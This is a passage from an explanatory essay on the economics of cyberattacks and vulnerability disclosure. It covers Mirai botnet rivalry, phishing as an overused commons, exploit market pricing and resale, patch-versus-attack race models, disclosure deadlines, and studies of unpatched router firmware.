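Thefts from bridges have become more frequent but typically smaller. *Attack Patterns in Cross-chain Bridges* (2026) lists 10 incidents in 2022, with total losses of $1.89 billion, and 19 in the first eight months of 2026, with losses of $427.5 million. The median loss fell from $90 million to $4.3 million. If the funds at risk are smaller too, it takes fewer copycats to empty them, so publishing an exploit adds less to total losses after the first few thefts.

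### Thirty-nine versions of one botnet

A *botnet* is a collection of hijacked devices under one operator's control. In late 2016, a botnet called Mirai spread through poorly protected routers and other internet-connected devices, which its operators used to flood their targets with traffic. Someone soon published Mirai's source code, and other criminals used it to build their own botnets.

In *Examining Mirai's Battle over the Internet of Things*, Griffioen and Doerr (2020) studied how these botnets competed. For six weeks in early 2018, they ran 7,500 decoys that looked like vulnerable devices and received 300 million login attempts from 203,920 sources. They identified 39 versions of the malware. The largest version was on about 75,000 devices, the original Mirai on 62,000 and the third largest on 23,000.

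About 27,200 devices became infected on an average day, and about 26,800 became clean again. Of the new infections, 88.5% were on devices that attackers had exploited before. Griffioen and Doerr concluded that the battle was "largely a zero-sum game," in which one botnet grew mostly at the expense of the others.

Attackers create much of this rivalry themselves. Two botnets could conceivably use the same router, but Mirai blocks other attackers from getting in after it, making the device what economists call excludable. This lasts only until the device restarts, which removes the malware and leaves the device as vulnerable as before. On average, another infection followed 33 hours later, sometimes by the same version and sometimes by a rival.

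*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues) had already reported that Mirai's descendants were competing for vulnerable devices. After its early growth, the infected population it measured fluctuated between 200,000 and 300,000. Griffioen and Doerr's total was at the bottom of that range, even though they counted every device seen over six weeks. Dozens of new operators had appeared, but the number of infected devices had evidently not grown in proportion.

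Competition for devices limited the size of each botnet, but the newcomers may still have kept more devices infected overall. Some operators specialized in the devices on particular networks, and they improved their lists of likely passwords by copying from rivals, so together they may have reached devices that the original Mirai would have missed. Each infected device infected only 1.0033 others on average, barely enough to keep the malware going, and Griffioen and Doerr found that it would have died out if operators had not kept reseeding it. With more operators reseeding, a vulnerable device probably spent less time clean.

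### Is phishing really an overused commons?

Herley and Florêncio backed their comparison of phishing to an overused pasture with a mathematical model. They let *X* stand for the money that phishers could potentially steal, *f*(*X*) for the rate at which this pool grows when left alone, and *H* for the amount that phishers take. They also allowed for each stolen dollar to remove *m* dollars from the pool, where *m* is at least 1, because a victim who has lost money becomes more careful with what remains. The pool then changes at the rate

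d*X*/d*t* = *f*(*X*) − *mH*.

The pool is stable when *H* = *f*(*X*)/*m*, so phishers can keep stealing only as much as its growth allows. They steal nothing if they send no messages, and eventually nothing if everyone receives convincing phishing messages every day, because the pool empties. The amount they can steal year after year peaks somewhere between these extremes.

Herley and Florêncio concluded that phishers steal less in total as phishing gets easier. Cheaper tools attract more phishers, who further deplete the pool of money available to steal. A growing number of phishing emails would then suggest that phishers are failing, just as trawlers stay at sea longer when fish are scarce.

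This conclusion holds only if there are already too many phishers. Suppose the first phisher could make almost $10,000 a year, and every additional thousand phishers reduce each phisher's income by $1,000. People take up phishing until it pays no more than their other work.

| Yearly income from other work | Number of phishers | Total stolen per year |
|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | 2,000 | $16 million |
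| $5,000 | 5,000 | $25 million |
| $2,000 | 8,000 | $16 million |

If phishing becomes accessible to people who could earn $5,000 elsewhere, instead of only those who could earn $8,000, thefts rise from $16 million to $25 million. Thefts fall only when people who could earn even less elsewhere join. A new phishing kit could therefore raise or lower total losses, and we can't tell which without knowing how crowded phishing already is.

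Herley and Florêncio had evidence that phishing paid badly. In February 2007, PayPal's chief security officer said that phishing wasn't among the company's top five sources of loss. The two researchers also found that common estimates of phishing losses came from surveys in which the share of people reporting a loss was usually smaller than the margin of error. The surveys then averaged respondents' claimed losses without checking them. Herley and Florêncio reckoned that recent public estimates were up to fifty times too high. The average phisher makes hundreds of dollars a year rather than thousands, according to Dark Reading's article on their work, *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job*.

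But low earnings alone don't show that phishers have depleted the pool. Phishing could always have been a hard way to make money. To tell which explanation is right, we would need to know whether average takings fall as more phishers join, but Herley and Florêncio acknowledged that most of the available data measured phishing activity rather than money.

More recent data fit their account but don't confirm it. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* summarizes the security firm Mandiant's investigations of 2025 break-ins. Email phishing had fallen to a fraction of its former share, while voice phishing, in which the criminal talks to the victim, accounted for 11% of cases with a known starting point. Criminals may have switched because too many of them were competing for the same email victims, but they may also have switched because automated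 filters are much better at stopping mass email than a persuasive phone call. Mandiant also investigates break-ins at organizations, whereas Herley and Florêncio were mainly interested in theft from ordinary people's accounts.

Their discussion of misinformation has held up better as a warning about publicity. They observed that people keep working a depleted commons if they overestimate their prospects or hope for one lucky break, and they blamed exaggerated reports of phishing profits for a steady supply of newcomers. English privateers benefited from the opposite mistake in the late 1620s, when they made unusually large profits from raiding Spanish and French ships. Competitors stayed away at first because the raids were dangerous and because they underestimated how much bullion Spain was shipping, but the extra profits disappeared within four years. News that an exploit is profitable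 may therefore attract as many attackers as the exploit code.

### Spies who use the same flaw

In 2025, at least two groups of attackers exploited a flaw that Microsoft had not yet patched in SharePoint Server, which organizations use to store and share documents. At least three more exploited it after Microsoft released patches in late July. Several groups also exploited a flaw in SAP NetWeaver, a platform for business software, before SAP issued a patch in April 2025, and several suspected Chinese espionage groups exploited it afterward.

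The first groups evidently didn't use up the opportunity, since others still found the flaws worth exploiting. But we can't tell from Mandiant's counts whether any two groups copied the same files. They could have broken into different organizations and so had no reason to compete. The counts are also uncertain because Mandiant tracks clusters of related activity, and two clusters can turn out to be the same people.

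Spies have plenty of time to overlap. Espionage break-ins in Mandiant's data went unnoticed for a median of 122 days, compared with 14 days for all break-ins. During that time, two spies can read the same email without either getting less of it.

Spies endanger each other mainly by getting caught, because defenders who investigate one may find the rest. Criminals can expose them too. One group used the SharePoint flaws to install ransomware, which victims are meant to notice.

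Spies may also have to compete for the gains from the information they steal. If two companies steal the same unreleased product design, each has a complete copy, but they will have to compete for the same customers. Two governments that read the same diplomatic cables to prepare for different negotiations do not compete in this way.

### Ransomware and disruption

Ransomware gangs can profit by locking a victim's files and by threatening to publish copies of them. Locking is highly rival because a gang can't sell the victim access to files that another gang still has locked. Several gangs can hold copies of the same files, but the value of those copies as a threat is rival. In September 2025, for example, extortionists emailed companies and claimed to have stolen documents from their Oracle business software. A company that pays such a demand does so to keep the documents private. If it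 learns that a second gang has the same documents, paying the first gang will no longer achieve that, so it has less reason to pay either one.

Two criminal groups in the same network may be partners rather than rivals. In 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, one group broke in and passed the access to another, up from 4% in 2022. The median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours to 22 seconds. Earlier break-ins were the most common known starting point for ransomware attacks, at 30%. Such groups divide the work, and the second would earn less without the first, so counting the attackers in a network would overstate how much they compete.

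Attackers who want to cause disruption can help one another without agreeing to. The Mirai botnet's first traffic floods exceeded 600 gigabits per second, twice the previous record, and disrupted large internet companies such as OVH and Dyn. If two botnet operators want the same website offline, their traffic adds up. Both get what they want if the site goes down, even if they are competing for the routers that send the traffic.

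Destroying data is different again, because attackers don't have to share the satisfaction of causing harm. In one case Mandiant investigated, attackers wiped millions of backup files from cloud storage. Someone else who wanted those backups gone would have had nothing left to do, but no reason to be disappointed. The losses at one victim stop growing once everything is gone, as they did at Nomad, but a second attacker can move on to another victim.

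### What would a buyer pay to be the only one?

Exploit prices offer another way to find out whether attackers compete. A large premium for exclusive use would suggest that sharing an exploit reduces what each user gains from it, because buyers would otherwise have little reason to pay extra.

Brokers advertise prices to attract sellers, and those prices are a poor guide to what buyers actually pay. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) mentions lists that offer $7 million for a set of exploits that takes over an iPhone and $9 million for one that needs only a text message and no action by the victim. The broker Operation Zero has advertised up to $20 million, but a US court case indicates that actual sales under that ceiling came to about $162,000 per exploit, less than 1% of it. The exploits in the case may not have been the kind that would have earned the top price, so this doesn't mean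 that sellers get 1% of what they should.

Prices are also hard to compare because buyers pay for different things. Some buy knowledge of a flaw, some a working exploit, some a chain of exploits that together take over a device, and some only the resulting access. For example, US prosecutors documented prices of $10,000 to $75,000 for each compromised email account in China's hacking trade. The buyer gets somebody's messages but doesn't learn how to break into another account.

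Ellis finds that buyers differ on whether they want exclusivity. At the top of the market, buyers of complete chains demand exclusivity and ongoing maintenance. Commercial spyware companies instead spread the cost of one chain over many government customers, who pay regularly to use it. Ellis cites a study that found government customers of the spyware industry in more than 80 countries. Evidently many governments will pay for a capability that others have too. This fits the idea that spies do not use up one another's gains, although governments that buy the same spyware may be watching entirely different people.

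Some of the premium at the top of the market could reflect fear of discovery rather than competition. Suppose that access to a ministry's email is worth $100,000 a month to a spy agency, and that each agency using an exploit has a 5% chance every month of alerting the vendor, which then patches the flaw for everyone. A sole user can expect 20 months of access, counting the month of discovery, worth $2,000,000. If five agencies use the exploit independently, the monthly chance that at least one gives it away is

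1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

Each agency can then expect only about 4.4 months, worth $442,000. An agency would pay up to $1,558,000 more to be the only user, even if the other four would take nothing from it.

A researcher could separate the two motives by looking at exploits for devices that no longer receive patches. If buyers still paid much more for exclusivity, fear of a patch could not be the reason, though they might still worry about other defenses. The researcher could also compare exploits for stealing from a single fund with exploits for spying. If both are equally likely to be discovered, competition should raise the exclusivity premium more for the theft exploits.

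Falling prices are just as hard to interpret. The broker Zerodium cut its advertised payment for one type of iPhone exploit from $1.5 million to $1 million because of oversupply. But buyers would treat similar exploits as alternatives even if they lost nothing by sharing any one of them. Ellis says that detection, patches and independent discovery also reduce an exploit's value. He calls an exploit that defenders have caught "worse than worthless" because it can reveal who used it and how.

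Publication can reduce an exploit's price to nothing, but attackers may still profit from using it, and it may do more harm than an exploit worth a million dollars. A ransomware gang doesn't care whether it gets into a network through a secret flaw, a published one or a stolen password.

### Why the price collapses when buyers can resell

The price of an exploit can collapse without publication. *Reselling Information* (Ali, Chen-Zion and Lillethun, 2020) shows that a seller who starts with a monopoly can lose almost all bargaining power after a single sale. The model covers any information that buyers can use and pass on.

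Suppose one seller has information worth $100,000 to each of two buyers. If buyers can't resell it, the seller bargains with each separately. The seller and each buyer split the gain from their deal equally, so each buyer pays $50,000 and the seller makes $100,000.

Now let buyers resell. Once one has bought the information, the other can get it from either of two people. Each would rather accept a low price than lose the sale to the other. The remaining buyer has little to lose by waiting, because another chance to buy will come soon. If *p* is the price as a share of the information's value, the bargain satisfies

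*p*(1 − *γ*) = (1 − *p*)(1 − 2*γ*).

Here *γ* is the chance that the buyer meets one particular seller before the other, reduced slightly to account for delay. The left side is what that seller gains by trading now instead of waiting and perhaps losing the sale. The right side is what the buyer gains by trading now, which is only that he avoids a delay. As opportunities to trade become more frequent, *γ* approaches one half, the right side approaches zero, and *p* has to approach zero too. If *γ* is 0.49, the second buyer pays about $3,800 instead of $50,000.

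The first buyer can foresee this. If both buyers expect to be able to buy at every opportunity, neither will pay much to go first, so even the first price falls toward zero. The seller can do better by choosing one buyer and refusing to sell to the other until the chosen one has paid. The chosen buyer then gains nothing by waiting and pays about $50,000, after which the price collapses. Ali and colleagues proved that, without some further device, a seller can never collect much more than the information is worth to one buyer, however many buyers there are.

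In the pool example, the seller could charge nine buyers up to $80,000 each only if the buyers didn't pass the exploit on. If they could all resell it freely, the limit that Ali and colleagues found implies that the seller would get no more than about $80,000 in total, which is a strong reason to use the exploit instead of selling it.

Ali and colleagues also found a way around the problem. Before releasing the information, the seller can sell worthless tokens, one fewer than the number of buyers. The buyer left without a token must buy the information first, at a high price, and the others can then get it almost free. Buyers will therefore pay nearly as much for a token as they would have paid for the information, and the seller earns about as much as if resale were impossible. Ali and colleagues suggest that a seller might get a similar result by dividing information into pieces that are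 useful only together and charging for each piece.

Spyware companies can prevent resale more simply, by charging customers to use an exploit without giving them the code. Ellis describes the top of the exploit market as a closed network in which buyers and sellers rely on personal recommendations. Somebody who resold an exploit there could lose access to future ones, a risk that the resale model leaves out.

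Ali and colleagues assumed that the information is worth the same to each buyer no matter how many others have it, so the price collapse in their model doesn't come from attackers competing for victims. The price would collapse even if the buyers were spies who never interfered with one another. A low price for a widely shared exploit is therefore not evidence that its users are dividing a fixed gain.

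Competition for victims can keep the price of an exploit up. Ali and colleagues mention earlier work by Muto, which found that buyers may refuse to resell information that becomes less valuable to them when others have it. Someone who buys an exploit to empty a single fund has good reason to keep it secret until the money is gone. A spy who can copy the same files again next month has less to lose by reselling the exploit, as long as the next user doesn't get caught.

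## What changes when a patch can close the opportunity?

A software flaw can disappear at any time, because the vendor can release a patch and owners can install it, whereas a buried chest stays where it is until somebody digs it up. Publication also alerts those owners to the flaw, which starts a race between attackers and defenders. A published treasure map doesn't start this race, because nobody guards the chest.

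### A race between attacks and patches

Suppose that attackers compromise exposed machines at a daily rate *a* and owners patch them at a daily rate *d*. A machine stops being exposed when either an attacker or a patch reaches it. Attackers get there first in *a* out of every *a* + *d* cases, so the share of machines that they eventually compromise is

*a*/(*a* + *d*).

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi et al., 2026) uses the same formula for the chance that an attacker finds a flaw before the defender does.

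Suppose a researcher publishes a flaw together with a patch. Attackers compromise 2% of the exposed machines a day (*a* = 0.02) and owners patch 8% a day (*d* = 0.08), so attackers eventually compromise 20% of the machines. If the vendor runs the software on its own servers, it can fix every copy centrally. If that fix takes half a day on average (*d* = 2), attackers compromise only about 1%.

Now suppose that the researcher tells only the vendor, and no patch appears for 90 days. A few attackers already know of the flaw and compromise machines at a rate of 0.1% a day (*a* = 0.001). By the end of the period they have reached

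1 − *e*^(−0.001 × 90) ≈ 9%

of the machines. The other 91% are still exposed. If publication and slow patching follow, attackers eventually get 27% of all machines, which is worse than the 20% from publishing on the first day. But that comparison assumes that a patch was ready on the first day. If the vendor needs 30 days to write one and the researcher publishes immediately, attackers have a month without competition from patches and eventually get 56%.

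Real owners may patch more slowly than 8% a day, a rate that implies an average of 12.5 days. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of about 63 days for the software sector to fix a flaw. At that pace, attackers would get more than half of the machines even if a patch were available from the start. Owners also differ. If a tenth never install the patch, attackers can eventually reach all of their machines, and the 20% in the first example becomes 28%.

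Patching also affects how much attackers compete. Suppose there are 10,000 machines and each attacker compromises 0.1% of the exposed ones per day.

| Average wait for a patch | Machines taken by one attacker | Machines taken by twenty attackers | Average for each of the twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 days | 5,000 | 9,524 | 476 |
| 12.5 days | 123 | 2,000 | 100 |
| Half a day | 5 | 99 | 5 |

With slow patching, twenty attackers together take fewer than twice as many machines as one would alone, because most of the machines each attacker takes would otherwise have gone to another. With fast patching, they take about twenty times as many as one would, because the patch reaches nearly every machine before any attacker does. Fast patching therefore protects most owners but reduces competition among attackers. If the number of machines taken per attacker stays steady as more attackers join,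 that could mean that the pool of vulnerable machines is very large, or that patches closed it before the attackers had to compete.

The formula assumes the attack rate stays constant, but attackers may attract others by sharing tools or drawing attention to the flaw. Cosandal and colleagues let the number of attackers grow until somebody patches the flaw. Suppose it grows by 10% a day, while the chance that the defender still hasn't found the flaw falls by 8% a day. The growth outpaces the decline, so the rare flaws that stay open for a long time attract enough attackers to make the average number of attacks per flaw infinite. Real attackers would run out of machines long before that, but the same growth could still lead a few neglected flaws to account for most attacks.

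Cosandal and colleagues also show that finding flaws quickly isn't enough if the vendor can't fix them quickly. In their model, if a vendor can fix ten flaws a week and receives five, each fix takes an average of 1.4 days, including time in the queue. If it receives nine a week, the average rises to seven days. Time the vendor spends on one flaw can't be spent on another, so publishing one can delay the patch for another.

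### How long should a vendor have?

A vendor may be slow to release a patch because it pays for the patch while its customers suffer much of the damage from attacks. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, asked how a coordinator such as CERT/CC should respond. The coordinator sets a deadline after which it will publish the vulnerability, and the vendor decides when to release its patch. The best deadline lies between immediate publication and permanent secrecy, because the vendor needs both time to write a patch and pressure to release it.

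We can see why by adding a deadline to the patch model. Suppose the vendor needs at least 30 days to write a patch, finishes on the deadline if it can, and would take a year with no deadline. Attackers compromise 0.1% of exposed machines a day while the flaw is secret and 2% a day after it is published. Owners install the patch at 8% a day once it exists, and the vendor publishes the flaw along with the patch if the coordinator hasn't already published it.

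| Deadline | Patch arrives | Machines eventually compromised |
|---|---|---|
| None allowed: publish at once | Day 30 | 56% |
| 7 days | Day 30 | 50% |
| 30 days | Day 30 | 22% |
| 90 days | Day 90 | 27% |
| No deadline | Day 365 | 44% |

The best deadline here is 30 days, but the coordinator may not know how long the work takes. If the vendor needs 60 days, a 30-day deadline leads to publication without a patch and a total of 57%, while a 90-day deadline still gives 27%. Allowing two months too many adds five percentage points in the first case, compared with thirty for allowing one month too few in the second. This uncertainty is a reason to set a longer deadline, and perhaps part of why 90 days, with a possible 30-day extension, became the industry norm.

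The case for giving a vendor more time depends on how many attackers already know of the flaw. If they compromise 1% of exposed machines each day before publication, they reach 67% in total when the vendor takes 90 days, compared with 56% under immediate publication and 41% under a 30-day deadline. Landolt and colleagues list three conditions under which a deadline works: attackers don't already know of the flaw, the vendor patches it before anyone rediscovers it, and turning the patch into an exploit takes long enough for users to update.

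Arora and colleagues also recognize that a deadline affects both the speed and the quality of a patch. The table does not include quality. If a vendor meets a 30-day deadline with a patch that doesn't work, it has given attackers the details of the flaw and left every machine exposed.

### What attackers learn from a patch

Even if a vendor releases a patch without describing the flaw, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program, find what changed and work backward to an exploit. Fershtman and colleagues therefore treat an update as both useful and risky. In their model, a firm sets the price of its software and announces whether it will disclose flaws and issue updates. Customers, who differ in how much they value the software and how much damage hackers could do to them, decide whether to buy it and whether to install the updates. Fershtman and colleagues work out when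 a firm would choose disclosure and what happens if a regulator makes it compulsory.

Suppose a flaw affects 10,000 customers. If the firm keeps quiet, there is a 20% chance that hackers find the flaw themselves and attack everyone, so the expected number of victims is 2,000. If the firm issues an update, hackers certainly learn of the flaw but can attack only those who haven't installed it. The update reduces the expected number of victims only if more than 80% of customers install it.

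Counting victims can be misleading when some customers have much more to lose than others. If 1,000 customers would each lose $10,000 and the other 9,000 would each lose $100, expected losses under secrecy are $2,180,000. If the firm issues the update and only the 1,000 with the most to lose install it, hackers attack the other 9,000. That is more than four times the expected number of victims under secrecy, but total losses fall to $900,000. Disclosure can therefore reduce total damage by shifting it to people who don't install updates.

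The 20% chance of discovery depends on what hackers do. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* adds a hacker who decides whether searching for a zero-day is worth the cost. In this model, disclosure can be the best policy only if searching is cheap. When it is expensive, hackers may never look, and an update then reveals a flaw they wouldn't have searched for. If cheap searching raises the chance of discovery to 80%, disclosure reduces the number of victims in the example as long as just over 20% of the firm's customers install the update.

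Landolt and colleagues compare how long an attacker takes to build an exploit with how long a vendor takes to ship a patch. The attacker can find the flaw independently or wait for the patch and work backward from it. The vendor has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. Each side gets one attempt a week at its current step. Landolt and colleagues assume success rates for the case where both sides use Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic. At those rates, an independent attacker needs about seven weeks on average to build an exploit, and the vendor needs about ten to ship a patch. An attacker who starts from the patch needs another three and a half weeks after it ships. By then, fewer than four in ten users have installed it.

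These rates are rough because Landolt and colleagues had a panel of AI models estimate them from test results. The weekly steps also seem to favor defenders, since the paper notes that working backward from a patch now takes hours instead of days or weeks. More generally, they find that attackers stop relying on patches once users install them fast enough, which in the model means everyone updating within a little over two weeks.

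Attackers who watch for code changes can also get a head start on users who wait for a security notice. *X.js* (2026) tracks flaws in packages for Node.js, a system for running JavaScript outside a browser, and presents evidence that this head start has shrunk. The share of patches released within the 30 days before the public notice rose from 41% in 2021 to 90% in 2026. Since 2023, the median gap between patch and notice has been between one and five days. No more than 17% of patches in any year came out after the notice.

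A patch may be worth releasing even if it reveals a flaw to attackers, because fixing a flaw they haven't found can put it out of their reach, as *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) notes. But the patch removes only that flaw, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) warns that AI will probably help attackers prepare several exploits for the same target so that one patch doesn't stop them. The pool then remains open to them after one exploit stops working.

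### A secret that wears out with use

In the examples so far, the date of the patch doesn't depend on how much attackers use the flaw. But attacks can reveal a secret flaw to defenders. Suppose defenders notice each use with probability *p*. On average, attackers can use the flaw 1/*p* times before defenders discover it, however many attackers share it. If *p* = 0.001, they get 1,000 uses on average. One attacker might take months to use them up, while a large group could do it in an afternoon.

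Defenders also need time to respond. If *n* attackers each use the flaw *u* times a day and the fix takes *L* days, attackers get another *nuL* uses before it is ready. The expected total is

1/*p* + *nuL*.

With five uses a day for each attacker and a ten-day fix, the totals are as follows.

| Attackers | Average time to discovery | Uses before discovery | Uses during the fix | Total for each attacker |
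|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 days | 1,000 | 50 | 1,050 |
| 10 | 20 days | 1,000 | 500 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 5 hours | 1,000 | 50,000 | 51 |

Attackers have to divide the 1,000 uses before discovery, but each also gets 50 uses during the fix, no matter how many others there are. Going from 10 attackers to 1,000 therefore cuts each attacker's uses from 150 to 51 but raises the total from 1,500 to 51,000, a 34-fold increase. Taken alone, the drop per attacker would look like competition for a fixed total.

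If the vendor could fix the flaw in an hour, ten attackers would get just over 1,000 uses in total, and 1,000 attackers would get only about 1,200. Attackers who share a secret flaw divide a fixed number of uses only when the fix is fast. With the ten-day fix, groups of more than twenty attackers get most of their uses after discovery.

Defenders learn about a published flaw immediately, so attackers lose the 1,000 uses they would have had before discovery. But if publication also raises the number of attackers from 10 to 1,000, the vendor has to fix the flaw in about seven hours to keep the total below the 1,500 uses attackers would have had under secrecy. A private report to the vendor limits the total to 500 uses in this example, because it starts the ten-day fix without adding to the ten existing attackers.

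Some attackers are less careful than others, and one careless newcomer can get a secret discovered sooner. If defenders notice 5% of one attacker's uses and 0.1% of everyone else's, a group of ten can expect discovery after 3.4 days and about 170 uses, instead of 20 days and 1,000 uses. Sharing the secret with a careless attacker could therefore reduce total use, provided that attacker doesn't tell others.

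In early 2021, several groups were using the same secret flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, put the first known attack on January 3, 58 days before Microsoft released patches on March 2. According to SecurityBrief Asia, Matthieu Faou, who led the security company ESET's research into the attacks, said that some of the groups were exploiting the flaws before the patches came out, so they couldn't have built their exploits by working backward from the patches. The day after the release, ESET started to see many more groups attacking large numbers of Exchange servers.

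ESET's *Exchange servers under siege from at least 10 APT groups* (2021) reports attacks by more than ten groups and more than 5,000 affected email servers. On March 8, Unit 42 estimated that over 125,000 servers still lacked the patch. The vendor had already released it, but *L* in the model lasts until owners install it. Faou said that nearly all the groups were spies, with one apparent exception that mined cryptocurrency, so they may have had little reason to compete for victims.

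### Use it now or save it?

An attacker who knows that using an exploit might make it useless has a reason to wait for a better target or a more important moment. But if the attacker waits too long, somebody may patch the flaw anyway. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models this choice for governments that stockpile exploits.

They describe an exploit by two probabilities. Its *stealth*, *S*, is the chance that it will still work next year if its owner uses it now. Its *persistence*, *P*, is the chance that it will still work next year if the owner doesn't. The owner knows today's stakes and how often larger or smaller ones come up, but not when they will. The best policy is to choose a threshold and use the exploit whenever the stakes reach it.

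Let *q* be the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, *G* the average gain when they do, and *w* the value today of a dollar next year. The exploit's value *V* is then

*V* = *q*(*G* + *wSV*) + (1 − *q*)*wPV*.

The first term covers years in which the owner uses the exploit and may be able to use it again, and the second covers years of waiting. Solving for *V* gives

*V* = *qG* / [1 − *wP* + *qw*(*P* − *S*)].

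Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a die roll that sets each year's stakes from 1 to 6. They set *w* at 0.9 and stealth at half of persistence. If persistence is 80%, the best policy is to use the exploit on a roll of 3 or more, which makes the exploit worth 5.77. An owner who waits for a 6 gets only 2.94, because the exploit will often have stopped working by then. If persistence is 10%, the owner should use the exploit on any roll.

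Sharing an exploit can therefore change when its owner should use it, as well as what it is worth. Suppose five other groups acquire the exploit, and each has a 30% chance of exposing it during the year. Its persistence falls from 80% to about 13% (0.8 × 0.7⁵). If stealth is still half of persistence, the owner should stop waiting and use the exploit on any roll, and its value falls from 5.77 to about 3.7. Axelrod and Iliev reach a similar conclusion about the market for zero-days. If more people search for flaws, somebody is more likely to rediscover a stockpiled one, so its owner should use it sooner.

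The threat of a patch should hurry governments more than ordinary thieves. Axelrod and Iliev point out that the stakes hardly change from year to year for criminals who profit from stolen credit card details. These criminals gain nothing by waiting, so they should use an exploit as soon and for as long as they can. A government saving an exploit for a war might use it early if it expects it to be published. The rush after Microsoft's Exchange patches could have included groups that had been saving their exploits, as well as newcomers who learned from the patches. We can't tell from ESET's observations how many of each there were.

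Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to Stuxnet, malware that temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear enrichment plant. It relied on four zero-days, and a patch for any one of them could have weakened the attack, so Stuxnet's persistence was probably low. Its designers made it stealthy, and it escaped detection for 17 months. Low persistence, high stealth and high stakes all favor immediate use, and Stuxnet was apparently used immediately.

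Another of their examples comes from trade. In 2010 China controlled 97% of the world's exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics and cars. It halted exports during a dispute with Japan over a detained fishing captain, and Japan released the captain within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere. Axelrod and Iliev think China should have saved this power for something more important, because unused it would probably have lasted for years. The model fits both cases, but stealth and persistence are easier to judge afterward than when deciding whether to act.

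### Flaws that stay open

A patch helps only if the vendor makes one for every affected product. In *Responsible Disclosure is a Two-Way Street*, Tay, Nath and colleagues (2026) tested whether vendors do this for routers and cameras. Vendors often reuse code across models, so a flaw in one model may also exist in others. Instead of buying hundreds of devices, they ran the devices' built-in software, or *firmware*, on ordinary computers. They tried 54 publicly known exploits on 3,569 firmware versions from 566 models.

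Tay and colleagues found 467 combinations of a device model and an exploit that worked on it. Of these, 422 had never been disclosed, and they affected 290 models. For 181 of those models, even the latest firmware was vulnerable, so an owner could install every available update and still be open to a published exploit. They used a search engine for internet-connected devices to estimate that about 1.04 million devices of these models were online, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.84 to 1.24 million.

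One Netgear flaw shows how disclosures and patches can miss vulnerable devices. Tay and colleagues counted 15 affected models by combining their own tests with outside reports. The final disclosure mentioned ten of them. Netgear patched one and considered six others too old to support. An attacker can try the exploit on all 15, but an owner whose model is missing from the published list may wrongly conclude that it is safe.

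The search found about 1.88 million vulnerable devices that manufacturers no longer supported and about 60,800 that they still did. But the end of support doesn't explain every unpatched model. Of the 312 models vulnerable to at least one exploit, 139 were still supported when the exploit became public, and 109 of those remained undisclosed and unpatched.

Old flaws can also survive in newer products. Tay and colleagues found that an Asus router had the same flaw as an older model that Asus no longer supported. In the two routers' web server programs, 60% of the functions had more than 95% of their code in common. Somebody had reported the flaw in the older router, but Asus kept updating the newer one without fixing the flaw. The same patch would probably have worked for both with little extra effort.

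The totals are uncertain in both directions. When Tay and colleagues checked 60 of the 422 undisclosed combinations by hand, 13 were wrong, or 22%, although the paper gives the false-positive rate as 18.3%. If the errors were spread evenly across devices, the 1.04 million would fall to about 0.8 million. Nine of the 13 errors were crashes from other flaws, some of which attackers might be able to exploit. The search engine also misses many home devices because they aren't directly visible from the internet. The study counted devices that were open to attack and did not measure how many had been compromised.

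If nobody ever patches or discards a device, *d* is zero and *a*/(*a* + *d*) equals 1. Even a few attackers eventually compromise every device, and publication only makes this happen sooner. In practice, people replace their routers. If they do so after an average of five years, attackers who compromise 0.1% of exposed devices a day eventually get 65% of them. If publication raises the rate to 2% a day, they get 97%.

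## Does publishing exploit details cause more attacks, or earlier ones?

Immediate publication makes attacks happen earlier, but the study that tested this most directly found no increase in their total number. Studies that compare attacks before and after publication have found large increases. Both results can be true, because flaws that researchers don't publish immediately usually become public later.

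### The same number of attacks, but sooner

Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared attacks on flaws made public through full disclosure with attacks on flaws made public through limited disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor or security companies before everyone else. They used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems, which flag network traffic that looks like an attack. The alerts came from 960 firms, all clients of one US security company. They date from 2006 and 2007, according to Bhattacharya, who summarized the paper for a university course.

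Mitra and Ransbotham modeled how attacks on a flaw spread from firm to firm, how likely a firm was to suffer its first attack on a given day, and the total number of attacks. With full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached a larger share of firms, and the risk of a first attack was higher. But the total number was about the same, because the attacks ended sooner.

Invented figures show how these results fit together.

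| | Limited disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks per week | 20 | 40 |
| Weeks of activity | 50 | 25 |
| Total attacks | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Firms attacked | 200 | 250 |
| Attacks per firm | 5 | 4 |

More firms suffer attacks under full disclosure, but each suffers fewer of them.

This comparison is between publishing now and publishing later, so it doesn't show what would happen if a flaw stayed secret forever. The effect on the total number of attacks is also less settled than the effect on their timing. *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, an earlier version of the work that also used alerts from 960 firms, found that immediate disclosure slightly reduced the number of attacks. Neither version suggests that it greatly increases them.

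Losses can change even if the number of attacks doesn't, because alerts record attempts, including those that fail. If 80% of machines are still unprotected, about 800 of 1,000 random attempts will hit a vulnerable one, compared with about 400 if 40% are unprotected. Earlier attacks could therefore do more damage, unless full disclosure also leads defenders to protect their machines sooner.

### Why would the total stay the same?

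Full disclosure may only have led attackers to exhaust a limited supply of gains sooner. But attackers could keep trying even after those gains ran out, since someone scanning the internet may not know that another attacker has already robbed a particular firm. To test this explanation, we would need to know how many attackers there were and what each gained, but the alerts show only what reached the targets.

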